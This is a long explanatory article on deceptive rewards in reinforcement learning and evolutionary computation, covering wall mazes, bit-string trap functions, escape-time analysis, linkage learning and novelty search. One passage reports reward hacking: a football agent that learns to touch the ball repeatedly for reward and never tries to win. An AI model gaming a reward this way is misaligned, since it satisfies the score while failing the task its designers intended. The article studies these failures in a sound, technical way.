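# Deceptive dense rewards: when feedback about progress traps a learner short of its goal

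## What makes a reward deceptive

A reward is deceptive when it is highest at the goal, but following small increases in reward leads a learner somewhere else. Researchers in reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation, two fields that train programs by trial and error, use this idea to explain a common failure in which the score rises for a while, levels off well below what is possible, and stays there even with much more training.

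### How a learner uses reward

Reinforcement learning starts with an agent, the program that acts, and an environment, which is everything it acts on. At each step the agent is in some state (a robot's position, say, or the current frame of a video game) and picks an action. The rule by which it picks is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's job is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

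$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts.

During training, the agent acts under its current policy for an episode, such as one game or one walk through a maze. The algorithm then works out which actions came before high returns, changes the policy to make those actions more probable, and runs the agent again. Policy-gradient methods do this by estimating which direction of change in the policy's parameters would raise the expected return fastest, and taking a small step in that direction. Murphy notes that for many common kinds of policy, these methods provably converge to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves, though a better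 one may exist elsewhere.

The loop also has a weakness that training on a fixed dataset does not, because the agent's own actions produce its training data. As Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that greedily pursues immediate reward collects little other experience. It may therefore never find a strategy that earns more reward.

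Evolutionary algorithms face the same difficulty. They maintain a population of candidates, for instance many versions of one neural network with different weights. In each generation, the algorithm changes the candidates at random (mutation), sometimes mixes two of them, and scores the offspring with a fitness function, the counterpart of reward. Selection then lets the higher-scoring candidates produce more of the next generation. When Conti and colleagues evolve a controller for a simulated robot, its fitness is the reward it collects over an episode, so a trap in the reward is also a trap in the fitness.

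### Sparse, dense, deceptive

A sparse reward is zero everywhere except on success. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines a task's reward density as the share of its possible transitions that give more than the baseline reward, and calls the reward sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. Such a reward is easy to write because it requires only a test for success, but an agent that starts out acting almost at random may never pass that test, which makes the reward hard to learn from.

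A dense reward gives graded feedback often. For tasks with a place to reach, the usual way to get one is to pay out the distance that the success test already measures. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, set the two rewards side by side. The sparse one pays 1 in any state within a set radius of the goal and nothing elsewhere. The dense one also pays 1 inside that radius, but everywhere else it pays minus the distance $d$ that remains. Writing $r$ for the sparse reward and $\tilde r$ for the dense one,

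$$\tilde r = r - (1 - r)\,d.$$

Under $\tilde r$ every state has a reward value, and states nearer the goal have higher values. The value is still highest at the goal, so the dense reward keeps the global optimum of the sparse one. But it can add local optima. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) also describes this risk when distances are used to make rewards dense.

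Density describes how often feedback comes and deception describes where it leads the learner, so a reward can be deceptive even when positive feedback is rare. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. Survivors are few, so the reward is sparse. Suppose the robot is also told to minimise damage to itself, which seems sensible. Early on, exploring is much more likely to damage the robot than to find anyone, so the extra term may teach it to stay put. Something similar happened in Pitfall, an Atari game with 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms and small penalties for many actions. Reinforcement learning algorithms learned to stand still or to move back and forth near the start. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) uses the term "exploration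 adverse" for rewards like this, in which every action is penalised, only reaching the goal earns a positive reward, and doing nothing is always a local optimum.

### A wall between start and goal

The standard example of a deceptive reward is a U-shaped wall, open towards the start and closed towards the goal. Researchers still use mazes of this shape. *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?* (2025) has one on a five-by-five grid, with a distance reward. The board below is slightly larger. Each open cell shows its straight-line distance to the goal, in cell widths.

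| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| **2** | 6.1 | 5.1 | wall | wall | wall | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **3** | 6.0 (start) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | wall | 1.0 | 0 (goal) |
| **4** | 6.1 | 5.1 | wall | wall | wall | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **5** | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Entering any other cell gives a reward of minus the number in that cell.

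From A3 the agent steps right to B3, C3 and D3. The distance to the goal falls from 6.0 to 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0, so the reward rises by one point with each step, and no other move from A3, B3 or C3 gives as high a reward. D3 has walls to the right, above and below, so the agent can only move back to C3, where the distance is 4.0. The distance then grows to 5.0 at B3, 5.1 at B2 and 5.4 at B1, so the reward falls for four steps in a row. The agent can then move right along the top, where the distance falls to 4.5 at C1 and 3.6 at D1, but it doesn't get closer to the goal than D3 until its seventh move, to E1. The goal is eleven moves from D3. The only other route goes round the bottom and mirrors this one.

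An agent that has not yet entered the pocket faces a milder version of the same choice. From B3, the first two steps of the route around the pocket lose points, because they take the agent to distances of 5.1 and then 5.4 from the goal, while the step into the pocket gains one point.

Reaching the goal still gives the highest total reward. The ten-step route from A3 to G3 earns about −30 in total. Walking into the pocket and waiting there earns −33 over ten steps and loses another 3 with every step after that.

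Conti and colleagues built this trap for a simulated humanoid by rewarding it for distance travelled forwards and placing a small three-sided enclosure a short way in front of it. In all ten runs with plain evolution strategies, the evolutionary method they set out to improve, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there. In the maze in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022), the agent receives a penalty equal to its distance from the exit at every time step. An obstacle blocks the direct line, so the agent has to back away and take larger penalties before it can get out. Reaching the exit earns a bonus of 10,000, which makes it clearly the best outcome.

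*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) formally describes the problem with such rewards. A reward can be dense in structure and still "potentially sparse", meaning that some added shaping term would improve on the policy that always takes the best-paid next step. The board above fits that description because, from the start, the best-paid next step leads to D3 every time.

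### Deception is not misspecification

Many rewards produce the wrong behaviour without being deceptive. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for making contact with the ball. It may learn to touch the ball repeatedly and never try to win. Doing so earns the most reward available, so the agent hasn't missed a better option. The reward is misspecified because the designer chose to reward the wrong thing, and an agent that scores well on such a reward while failing the real task is reward hacking.

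Imagining a learner with unlimited time to search helps distinguish a deceptive reward from a misspecified one. The learner would eventually reach the goal under a deceptive reward, but under a misspecified reward it would end up at the wrong behaviour, more reliably than with limited search. Better search therefore fixes deception but makes misspecification worse.

Changing only the discount factor can turn one fault into the other on the board, even with the same distances and wall. Assume that episodes have no time limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the route to the goal has a discounted return of about −23 and staying in the pocket has about −33, so the reward is deceptive. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the returns are about −9.8 and −8.5. Staying in the pocket is then the best policy, and an agent that settles there has solved the problem its designer set.

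The literature on reward hacking has a stricter notion that does not follow this distinction. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true reward. Almost no proxy meets this standard, because over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), one of the two rewards must be constant.

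The distance reward on the board fails as well, even in the version that is given once per episode, for the final cell only. A policy that reaches the goal in two episodes out of five and otherwise ends back at the start averages −3.2. A policy that always ends in the pocket gets a higher score, −3.0, although it never reaches the goal. The reward is therefore deceptive and hackable, even though it has the right optimum. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy will do well or badly. The difference in scores may also explain why half-learned detours tend to disappear, because a learner that has started to find its way round the wall can still increase its reward by going back to the pocket.

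### A trap for which learner?

D3 is a local optimum for any agent that looks no more than six moves ahead, because six moves along the way out end at D1, at 3.6. An agent with a planner that compares seven-move sequences finds E1, at 2.8, and walks out. A learner that drew seven moves at random would find one of the two ways out about once in 8,192 draws.

The general definition makes this dependence explicit. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) defines a landscape as three things together: a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible solutions, a fitness function $f$, and a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}$, which lists the solutions within reach of each one. For a score to be maximised, a solution $b^+$ is a local optimum when

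$$f(b^+) \ge f(b) \quad \text{for all } b \in \mathcal{N}(b^+).$$

Changing $\mathcal{N}$ can change the local optima even if $f$ stays the same. *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (2019) illustrates this with bit strings. A search that can flip one bit at a time faces a different landscape from one that can swap the values of two bits, even though the problem and the scores are the same.

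With real learners the neighbourhood is harder to write down, since it depends on the algorithm, its settings and how much it explores. The effect shows up in experiments all the same. Trott and colleagues trained agents to move over a 13×13 grid and switch pixels on or off until they matched a target picture, with a reward that counted the wrong pixels. There is no wall here, and the agent never has to make the picture worse in order to finish it. Yet PPO, a policy-gradient method, made no progress. Early in training most switches are mistakes, so the agent quickly learned to stop switching. DQN, which estimates the value of each action and forces some random ones during training, gradually learned the task. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because DQN needed a denser reward than the one that pays only at the end.)

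*The many faces of optimism* (2008) reports a larger gap on a 50×50 maze with 1,000 points at the far corner and 500 at each of two other corners. An epsilon-greedy learner, which takes a random action with a fixed probability, found the 1,000-point corner in none of 20 runs when that probability was 0.2, and in 4 of 20 when it was 0.4. An optimistic exploration method called OIM found it in all 20.

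An algorithm's settings alone may determine whether a reward traps it. In the Atari game Seaquest, Conti and colleagues' evolution strategies (ES) got stuck at a score of 960. The agent dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air. An earlier team had run the same kind of algorithm with different settings and did not hit that particular trap. Conti and colleagues also qualify their claim about the humanoid's walking task without the enclosure, writing only that it does not appear to be deceptive, "at least for ES".

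### Where the fault lies

There are four main views. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that the objective itself can misdirect a search, and they propose novelty search, which ignores the objective and selects candidates for behaving in new ways. Another view is that the learner explores badly, and would get past the decoys if it sought out what it does not yet know instead of adding random actions to its current behavior. A third is that the reward is badly designed. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) shows one dense reward teaching far faster than another, and in *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* (2020), an agent that was trapped when using a plain distance measure escapes with a different one. The fourth is that a search should reward both progress and diversity. In *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020), a humanoid got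 around a U-shaped wall only when the algorithm pursued both.

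## Trap functions: deception defined exactly on bit strings

It is hard to specify exactly what a real learner can reach, but with short bit strings the problem is small enough to work out by hand. There are only 32 five-bit strings, so one can score each of them, average the scores over any group, and calculate how long a given algorithm takes to leave a local optimum. Researchers studying genetic algorithms in the 1980s and early 1990s defined deception on strings like these.

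### Patterns and building blocks

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are usually strings of bits. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) uses a typical one. It picks two strings from the population at random and, with a set probability, crosses them, so that each bit of the child comes from one parent or the other at random. Mutation then flips each bit of the child with probability $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the string, so one bit changes on average. After a batch of children has been produced, selection keeps the highest-scoring strings among the parents and children. Some other versions cut both parents at a single point and swap the tails, and others choose parents in proportion to their scores.

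Theorists analyse where such an algorithm goes using schemata (singular schema), which are patterns that fix some positions and leave the rest open. For example, `1***0` covers the eight five-bit strings that begin with 1 and end with 0. A schema's order is the number of positions it fixes, here two, and its average score is the mean score of the strings it covers. Two schemata compete if they fix the same positions but differ in at least one of the fixed bits, as `1***0` and `0***0` do.

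The algorithm scores only whole strings, but each string is a sample from many schemas. According to the schema theorem, which Liepins and Vose (1991) summarise in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, a schema should gain members in the next generation if its average score is above the population's and crossover does not break it up. Short patterns survive crossover best. Of the four places where a single cut can fall, only one is inside `11***`, but all four are inside `1***1`. The building-block hypothesis, which Yang explains in *Constructing Dynamic Test Environments for Genetic Algorithms Based on Problem Difficulty*, is that genetic algorithms succeed by joining good low-order patterns into good higher-order ones.

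A problem is deceptive when the short patterns that score well on average combine into the wrong string. *The program is still there* (2026) traces this idea to a 1987 paper by David Goldberg. Liepins and Vose give the extreme case an exact definition. Let $x^*$ be the single best string and $\bar{x}$ its complement, the string with every bit reversed. The function is fully deceptive if, in every competition between schemata of order less than $n$, the schema that contains $\bar{x}$ has the highest average. In other words, all the evidence short of the complete answer favours the string farthest from it. (How much of a genetic algorithm's difficulty this accounts for is disputed, and *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* treats deception as one factor among several.)

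Liepins and Vose credit Goldberg with the first fully deceptive function, on three bits. *Modeling epigenetic evolutionary algorithms* (2021) lists the values of a three-bit deceptive function by Goldberg, in which 111 scores 30 and 000 scores 28. Strings matching `00*` average 27, but those matching `11*` average only 15 because 110 scores 0.

### The five-bit trap

The most common test case needs only the number of ones in the string, $u$. *Effective linkage learning using low-order statistics and clustering* (2007) gives the five-bit version:

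$$\text{trap}_5(u) = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } u = 5 \\ 4 - u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The best string is 11111, with 5 points. Everywhere else, a one costs a point, so the score rises towards 00000, which gets 4.

The four open bits of `0****` contain two ones on average, so its average score is $4 - 2 = 2$. The fixed bit in `1****` raises the average number of ones to three, so the same formula gives $4 - 3 = 1$. But one of its 16 strings, 11111, scores 5 instead of the −1 the formula would give. Those six extra points, spread over 16 strings, raise the average to 1.375. The averages for the other orders are calculated the same way.

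| Order | Pattern of zeros | Average | Pattern of ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `0****` | 2 | `1****` | 1.375 |
| 2 | `00***` | 2.5 | `11***` | 1.25 |
| 3 | `000**` | 3 | `111**` | 1.5 |
| 4 | `0000*` | 3.5 | `1111*` | 2.5 |
| 5 | `00000` | 4 | `11111` | 5 |

Mixed patterns such as `01***` never score highest either, because each fixed 1 lowers the score by a point and the fixed 0 rules out the bonus. The trap is therefore fully deceptive, and the ordering reverses only when all five bits are fixed.

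These averages determine how selection changes the population. If selection picks parents from a large random population in proportion to score, the share of strings that begin with 0 rises from 50% to 59% in one round, and the same happens at the other four positions. The share of 11111 also rises, from 3.1% to 9.3%, which is more than the 7.4% that 00000 reaches. Selection alone would therefore favour the right answer if the population already contained it. Crossover undoes this advantage, because when 11111 mates with 00000 and each bit comes from either parent with equal probability, only one child in 32 is 11111 on average.

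A trap need not have these exact heights. In the general formula that Yang gives, the score falls in a straight line from $a$ at all zeros to 0 at $u = z$, and then climbs to $b$ at all ones. For a trap of $k$ bits to be deceptive on average, the ratio of the two peaks must satisfy a condition due to Kalyanmoy Deb and Goldberg:

$$\frac{a}{b} \ge \frac{2 - 1/(k - z)}{2 - 1/z}.$$

The five-bit trap has $a = 4$, $b = 5$ and $z = 4$. Its ratio $a/b$ is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.57, so the trap would stay deceptive until the decoy's value fell to about 2.9 points.

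Not all shorter traps built by the same recipe are deceptive. With two bits the scores are 1, 0 and 2, so `1*` averages 1 against 0.5 for `0*`, and the function isn't deceptive. With three bits, `00*` and `11*` tie at 1.5. Four bits are enough for deception, with 2.5 for `000*` and 2 for `111*`. *Improving genetic algorithms performance via deterministic population shrinkage* (2024) classifies the three sizes in the same way. Even in the two-bit trap, though, a search that flips one bit at a time gets stuck at 00, which scores 1 while both its neighbours score 0. Being a local optimum is a weaker property than being deceptive, but it determines how long mutation needs.

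### How long mutation takes to get out

Theorists usually calculate the escape time for the (1+1) EA, the simplest evolutionary algorithm. It holds one string, makes a copy in which each bit flips with probability $1/n$, and replaces the string with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

Suppose that $k$ bits of a string form a trap and all stand at zero, while the other $n - k$ bits are already right. A copy with between one and $k - 1$ ones in the trap scores less than its parent, so the algorithm throws it away. Partial progress never accumulates. The only way out is to flip all $k$ bits at once and leave the others alone, which has probability

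$$p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The second factor lies between $1/e$ and 1, so the expected number of tries, $1/p$, is at least $n^k$ and less than $en^k$. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) derives the same probability for jump functions, a family of test problems in which the score rises with the number of ones until only $k$ are missing, then falls until the string is all ones.

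In a string of 100 bits, escaping a two-bit trap takes about 27,000 tries, a three-bit trap 2.7 million and a five-bit trap 26 billion. When the five-bit trap is the whole string, escape still takes $5^5 = 3125$ tries on average, while drawing at random from the 32 possible strings would take 32. For a trap that covers a whole string of length $n$, *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) gives a running time on the order of $n^n$, compared with $2^n$ for random drawing.

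Larger mutations speed up the escape, within limits. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) shows that the best fixed mutation rate for a $k$-bit jump is $k/n$ rather than $1/n$. On the 100-bit string with a five-bit trap, this cuts the expected escape time from 26 billion tries to about 420 million. But the time still grows at least as fast as $n^k$ for any fixed $k$, as *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) notes. Crossover can slow this growth. The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm mutates heavily and then crosses its best mutant with the parent, which undoes many of the harmful changes. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) quotes a bound for this algorithm that grows only as $n^{k/2}$ for fixed $k$ when the settings suit the gap.

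An algorithm can also solve the whole-string trap quickly with an operator that can flip every bit at once, because the goal is the exact opposite of the decoy. *Fast Artificial Immune Systems* (2018) proves a time of about $n \log n$ for such an operator. *The program is still there* cites a 2006 result by Droste, Jansen and Wegener for the case where the designer hides the goal at an unknown string instead. Every algorithm that learns only from scores then needs as many queries as for a needle in a haystack, a function that is flat except at one string.

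### Many traps in one string

One hidden five-bit answer is easy to find, since there are only 32 candidates. The problem becomes hard when many traps are placed side by side and the learner isn't told where each one begins. A concatenated trap consists of $m$ blocks of $k$ bits, and its score is the sum of the blocks' trap functions. With 20 blocks of five bits, every combination of all-zero and all-one blocks is a local optimum for one-bit flips. There are $2^{20}$ of these, about a million, and only one is the goal. Qiao (2024), in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)*, proves that the (1+1) EA needs at most on the order of $\ln m \,(mk)^k$ evaluations, which is the earlier $n^k$ with a small extra factor of $\ln m$.

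Crossover can in principle avoid the $k$-bit jump. If one parent has solved the first block and another the second, a child can inherit both solutions without either block passing through its low-scoring intermediate strings. But crossover is unlikely to produce such a child unless it keeps blocks intact. With parents 11111 00000 and 00000 11111, taking each bit from a random parent gives only one child in 1,024 both solved blocks, while swapping a single whole block between the parents is enough to produce one.

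Algorithms that replace crossover with simple statistics run into the same problem. Some keep only the probability of a one at each position, which they update from the better strings and use to generate new strings. Pelikan notes that this method takes on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations when the score is just the number of ones, and gives concatenated five-bit traps as an example where it fails. It fails because zeros look better when each position is considered separately, as the first row of the table shows.

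Linkage learning means finding which bits belong together and then moving them together. The effect is easiest to see when the algorithm is given the correct grouping, which is the case Qiao analyses. GOMEA takes a string, copies one block into it from a random member of the population, and keeps the change only if the score improves, so a solved block is never lost. The population has to be large enough to contain a solved copy of every block by chance. A random five-bit block is all ones with probability 1/32, so 640 strings contain about 20 solved copies of each of the 20 blocks. The algorithm then only has to spread them. Qiao's bound is $m^3 2^k$ evaluations with high probability. Leaving out constants, this gives 256,000 evaluations for the 100-bit string, compared with 30 billion from the bound for mutation.

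A wrong grouping undoes this advantage. Qiao's example has three blocks of three bits, and each block scores 2, 1, 0 or 3 for zero, one, two or three ones. The string 111 011 011 scores 3. If the algorithm treats the first two blocks as one unit, it may replace them with 000 000. This raises the total to 4, so the algorithm accepts the change and loses the solved block, 111.

Qiao also ran the comparison, testing GOMEA against a genetic algorithm with ordinary position-by-position crossover, in which each child competes with the parent it most resembles. The tests used six blocks of four bits and 1,000 runs per setting. GOMEA's success rate approached 100% as the population grew. The genetic algorithm found the goal in only about half the runs, even with ten times GOMEA's time limit and a population size at which the solved blocks were nearly certain to be present.

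In a further experiment, Qiao found that the ordinary algorithm's success depended heavily on the height of the decoy. It did well on six-bit blocks worth 6 points at the goal and 1 at the decoy, because a child that broke a solved block could hardly make up the loss elsewhere. When Qiao raised the decoy but kept the same share of strings scoring above it, the ordinary algorithm failed unless its starting population was extremely lucky. GOMEA performed identically on both versions. The raised version wasn't fully deceptive, so the formal definition does not cover every function that defeats ordinary crossover.

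Telling an algorithm which bits belong together gives away much of the answer. A harder test is whether it can learn the grouping from scored strings, and there is good evidence that this is possible. Among the 32 settings of a five-bit block, only 00000 and 11111 score 4 or more, so in a sample of high-scoring strings the bits of a block tend to agree, even though each bit taken singly leans towards zero. The Bayesian optimisation algorithm (BOA) fits a model of such dependencies to the better strings and draws new strings from it. *iBOA* (2008) reports experiments in which the number of evaluations BOA needed grew roughly as $n^{1.69}$ on concatenated four-bit traps and $n^{2.04}$ on five-bit ones. Mutation alone would need about $n^4$ and $n^5$. The BOA exponents are fitted to measured runs rather than proved, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. *Optimization by Pairwise Linkage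 Detection, Incremental Linkage Set, and Restricted / Back Mixing* (2018) goes further and calls it well known that only algorithms that detect and preserve the structure solve concatenated traps efficiently.

A trap can also have more than one global optimum. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) constructs "bipolar" traps on an even number of bits, where all zeros and all ones are both global optima and every string that is half ones is a decoy. In the six-bit example, a string scores 1 if it is all zeros or all ones, 0 if it is one bit away from either, 0.35 if it has two or four ones, and 0.7 if it has three.

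Single bits now carry no information, because `0*****` and `1*****` have the same average. Pairs of bits are misleading because `01****` averages 0.44 and `00****` only 0.39, so the search drifts towards an even mixture of 0s and 1s. One block has 22 peaks, of which two are global optima and 20 are decoys. Two blocks have 484 peaks, including four global optima, and three blocks have 10,648, including eight. Deb and colleagues expect that a genetic algorithm may still solve these functions if its population is large enough to sample whole blocks and to distinguish small differences in their averages from noise.

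*SPEA2+* (2026) discusses a problem with two objectives. One is a trap on the string and the other is the same trap on its complement, so all ones and all zeros are both best compromises. Unless the algorithm removes duplicates, a small population needs exponential time to find both optima, because it fills with copies of the first one it finds.

### The same trap under a different search

Liepins and Vose found a way to remove deception without changing any scores. Their three-bit function, multiplied by six to avoid fractions, assigns 5 to 000, 2 to strings with a single one, 0 to strings with two ones, and 6 to 111. The algorithm works instead on code words, and a fixed rule turns each code word into one of the original strings. Under their rule, the code word for 000 is still 000, but the code word for 111 is 001.

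| Code word | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The decoy and the goal now differ by a single bit. The function is now what Liepins and Vose call fully easy, which means that the schema containing the best string has the highest average in every competition. For example, `00*` averages 5.5, while its three rivals average 1 each. A rule that makes the function fully easy always exists for their class of traps at any length above two, but choosing it requires knowledge of the function that a search normally lacks.

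Benito and colleagues keep the strings as they are and change how the algorithm scores them. Their test problem, DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, rewards blocks of $k$ ones counted from the left and scores the first incomplete block like a trap, with more points for fewer ones. The algorithm therefore repeatedly meets new local optima. The plain (1+1) EA needs on the order of $n^{k+1}$ iterations, because each escape takes on the order of $n^k$ iterations and the number of escapes is proportional to $n$.

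They compare this with two variants that run a hill climber on each new string, flipping the best single bit until nothing improves. In the Lamarckian variant, the improved string replaces the original. Mutation then has to flip only $k - 1$ of the zeros, because the climber flips the last one, and the time falls to order $n^k$. In the Baldwinian variant, the original string stays as it is but receives the score that the climber reached. Moving from 00000 to 10000, 11000 or 11100 then no longer lowers the score, because the climber would return to 00000 from any of them. The algorithm can therefore wander among these strings until it reaches one with four ones, from which the climber finds 11111. This takes on the order of $n^2$ iterations for every fixed $k$.

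Those counts exclude the climber's work. If each of its steps takes $n$ evaluations, the Baldwinian variant needs on the order of $n^4$ evaluations, and the other two need at most on the order of $n^{k+1}$. The Baldwinian variant is then slower than the others on blocks of two bits, about as fast on blocks of three, and faster on longer blocks.

Benito and colleagues review earlier results on two-bit blocks for UMDA, an algorithm that keeps one probability per position. UMDA solves the problem in on the order of $n^2 \log n$ evaluations when its population is large enough to keep the probabilities from drifting at random. The averages worked out above offer a likely explanation, because a two-bit trap is not deceptive position by position. Before this result was known, Lehre and Nguyen's proof that UMDA can take a time exponential in its sample size looked like evidence of a basic weakness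 against deception.

*Frequency Fitness Assignment* uses an algorithm that prefers strings whose scores have rarely come up so far, whether those scores are high or low. On the whole-string trap, scores near the decoy soon become common, so the search moves back down the slope towards the goal. Over 3,333 runs, the algorithm took almost exactly as long on this trap as on the simple problem of counting ones, where the slope leads towards the goal.

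## The view that the objective is at fault: novelty search in a maze and on a walking robot

Frequency fitness assignment still computes the score of every string, to favour strings with rare scores. Lehman and Stanley (2008) had already removed the score from selection altogether in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Their novelty search selects for new behaviour and uses the goal only to decide when to stop. They first tried it on a simulated robot in a maze, then added a walking robot and control experiments in *Abandoning Objectives*.

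### Stepping stones

An objective function rewards a candidate for how near it comes to the goal, but the only way to the goal may lead through candidates that are far from it. Lehman and Stanley call these candidates stepping stones and illustrate them with the finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger pushed into each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the most direct way to try to free them, but it fails. To loosen the tube, one has to push the fingers together, deeper into it. A score that measured how far apart the fingers were would penalise this necessary step.

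Their 2008 paper gives an example from robotics. A two-legged robot that has begun to swing its legs usually falls as quickly as one that hasn't, so a score based on distance walked doesn't reflect the improvement. Researchers have had to hang a simulated robot from a string to make such a score useful.

The more ambitious the goal, the less a designer probably knows about the stepping stones, and the harder it is to write a score that rewards them. Designers who do know them can train a system in stages, with a separate objective for each. Other remedies keep the population varied, add further objectives, let populations compete, or accept an occasional change for the worse. Lehman and Stanley review all of these and conclude that they reduce deception without removing its cause, because the search still follows an objective that may lead it the wrong way.

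They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time. This definition is much looser than the one for bit strings, and it leaves open whether the objective or the algorithm causes the failure. Their case therefore depends on experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and change only what it selects for.

Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for novelty is better than trying every candidate, even though novelty carries no information about where the goal lies, because there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. Countless different neural networks drive a robot to the same spot in a maze, and they all count as one behaviour if only the final spot matters. Their harder maze measures 200 by 200 units, and a robot solves it by finishing within five units of the goal. The maze's area is about 500 times that of a circle with a five-unit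 radius. A search that spreads its end points evenly should therefore reach the goal before long, even though the number of possible networks is unlimited.

This reply works only where the task limits what a candidate can do. Lehman and Stanley also imagine evolving a draughts player against a world-class opponent. Every early player would lose, so selecting for wins would not favour any of them. Novelty search would favour players that lose in new ways, and Lehman and Stanley expect it to exhaust the ways of losing and eventually find a way to win. They did not run this experiment, and there are far more ways to lose at draughts than there are places to stop in a maze.

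### How novelty search works

Novelty search can run on top of almost any evolutionary algorithm, because it changes only the score used for selection. It repeats four steps:

1. Run a candidate and record its behaviour characterisation, a few numbers that describe what it did. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the spot where the robot ended up.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates. Find the $k$ most similar ones and take the average distance to them. This average is the candidate's novelty.
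3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold $\rho_{\min}$, add the behaviour to the archive.
4. Let the most novel candidates produce offspring, and stop if any candidate has reached the goal.

If $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the distances from the behaviour of candidate $x$ to the $k$ behaviours most like it, its novelty is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k}{k}.$$

On the board with the U-shaped wall, novelty can rank two agents in the opposite order to the distance reward. Suppose three earlier agents ended in the pocket at D3 and one each at C3, B3 and A3, and let $k = 3$. Another agent that ends at D3 has three neighbours at distance zero, so its novelty is 0. An agent that ends at B1, on the way round the wall, is 2.0, 2.2 and 2.2 cells from its three nearest neighbours, so its novelty is about 2.2. The distance reward is higher for D3, at −3.0, than for B1, at −5.4. As more agents end at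 B1, its novelty also falls, and cells that no agent has reached become more attractive.

However, novelty search gives no extra score for reaching the goal. With the same six neighbours, an agent that reached the goal at G3 would have a novelty of 3.0, while one that ended in the corner at G1 would have 3.6.

The archive keeps the search from returning to places that the population has left. In the 2008 experiments, Lehman and Stanley adjusted the threshold to keep the archive growing slowly. The threshold started at 3.0, fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition, and rose by 20% if more than four candidates entered the archive within that many evaluations. They set $k$ to 15.

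Later tests suggest that these details matter less than the general scheme. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, compared settings on six mazes, with 30 runs per maze. Setting $k = 15$ gave the best success rate, or one not significantly different from it, with every type of archive they tried. An archive of randomly chosen candidates did better than one of the most novel candidates, and with $k = 5$ the search also worked without any archive. *BR-NS* (2021) notes that the behaviours stored in a conventional archive tend towards an even spread over everything the candidates can do, a property novelty search relies on in a maze.

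The same score is now used outside evolutionary computation. Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024), in *BEACON*, apply it to materials and molecules, where each evaluation may need an expensive experiment. They fit a statistical model to the results so far, use it to sample a plausible outcome for each untested candidate, and test the candidate whose sampled outcome is most novel. Chemists often want a wide range of outcomes for its own sake. Lehman and Stanley make the stronger claim that seeking variety can also be the better way to reach a particular goal.

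### NEAT and the two mazes

The robot in their maze has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicate the direction of the goal. A neural network converts these readings into a turning command and a speed command. The search has to find a network that drives the robot to the goal within 400 time steps.

Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves both the wiring of a network and the strengths of its connections. It starts with small networks. Most mutations adjust the strength of a connection, but some add a connection or a node, so the networks can grow more complex. NEAT labels each new piece of structure so that crossover can line up the matching parts of two parents. It also groups similar networks into species and reduces competition between the groups, which gives a new kind of wiring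 time to improve before it must compete with established ones.

This grouping already keeps the population varied, so if NEAT still gets stuck when it selects for fitness, the reason is not a lack of the usual protection for diversity.

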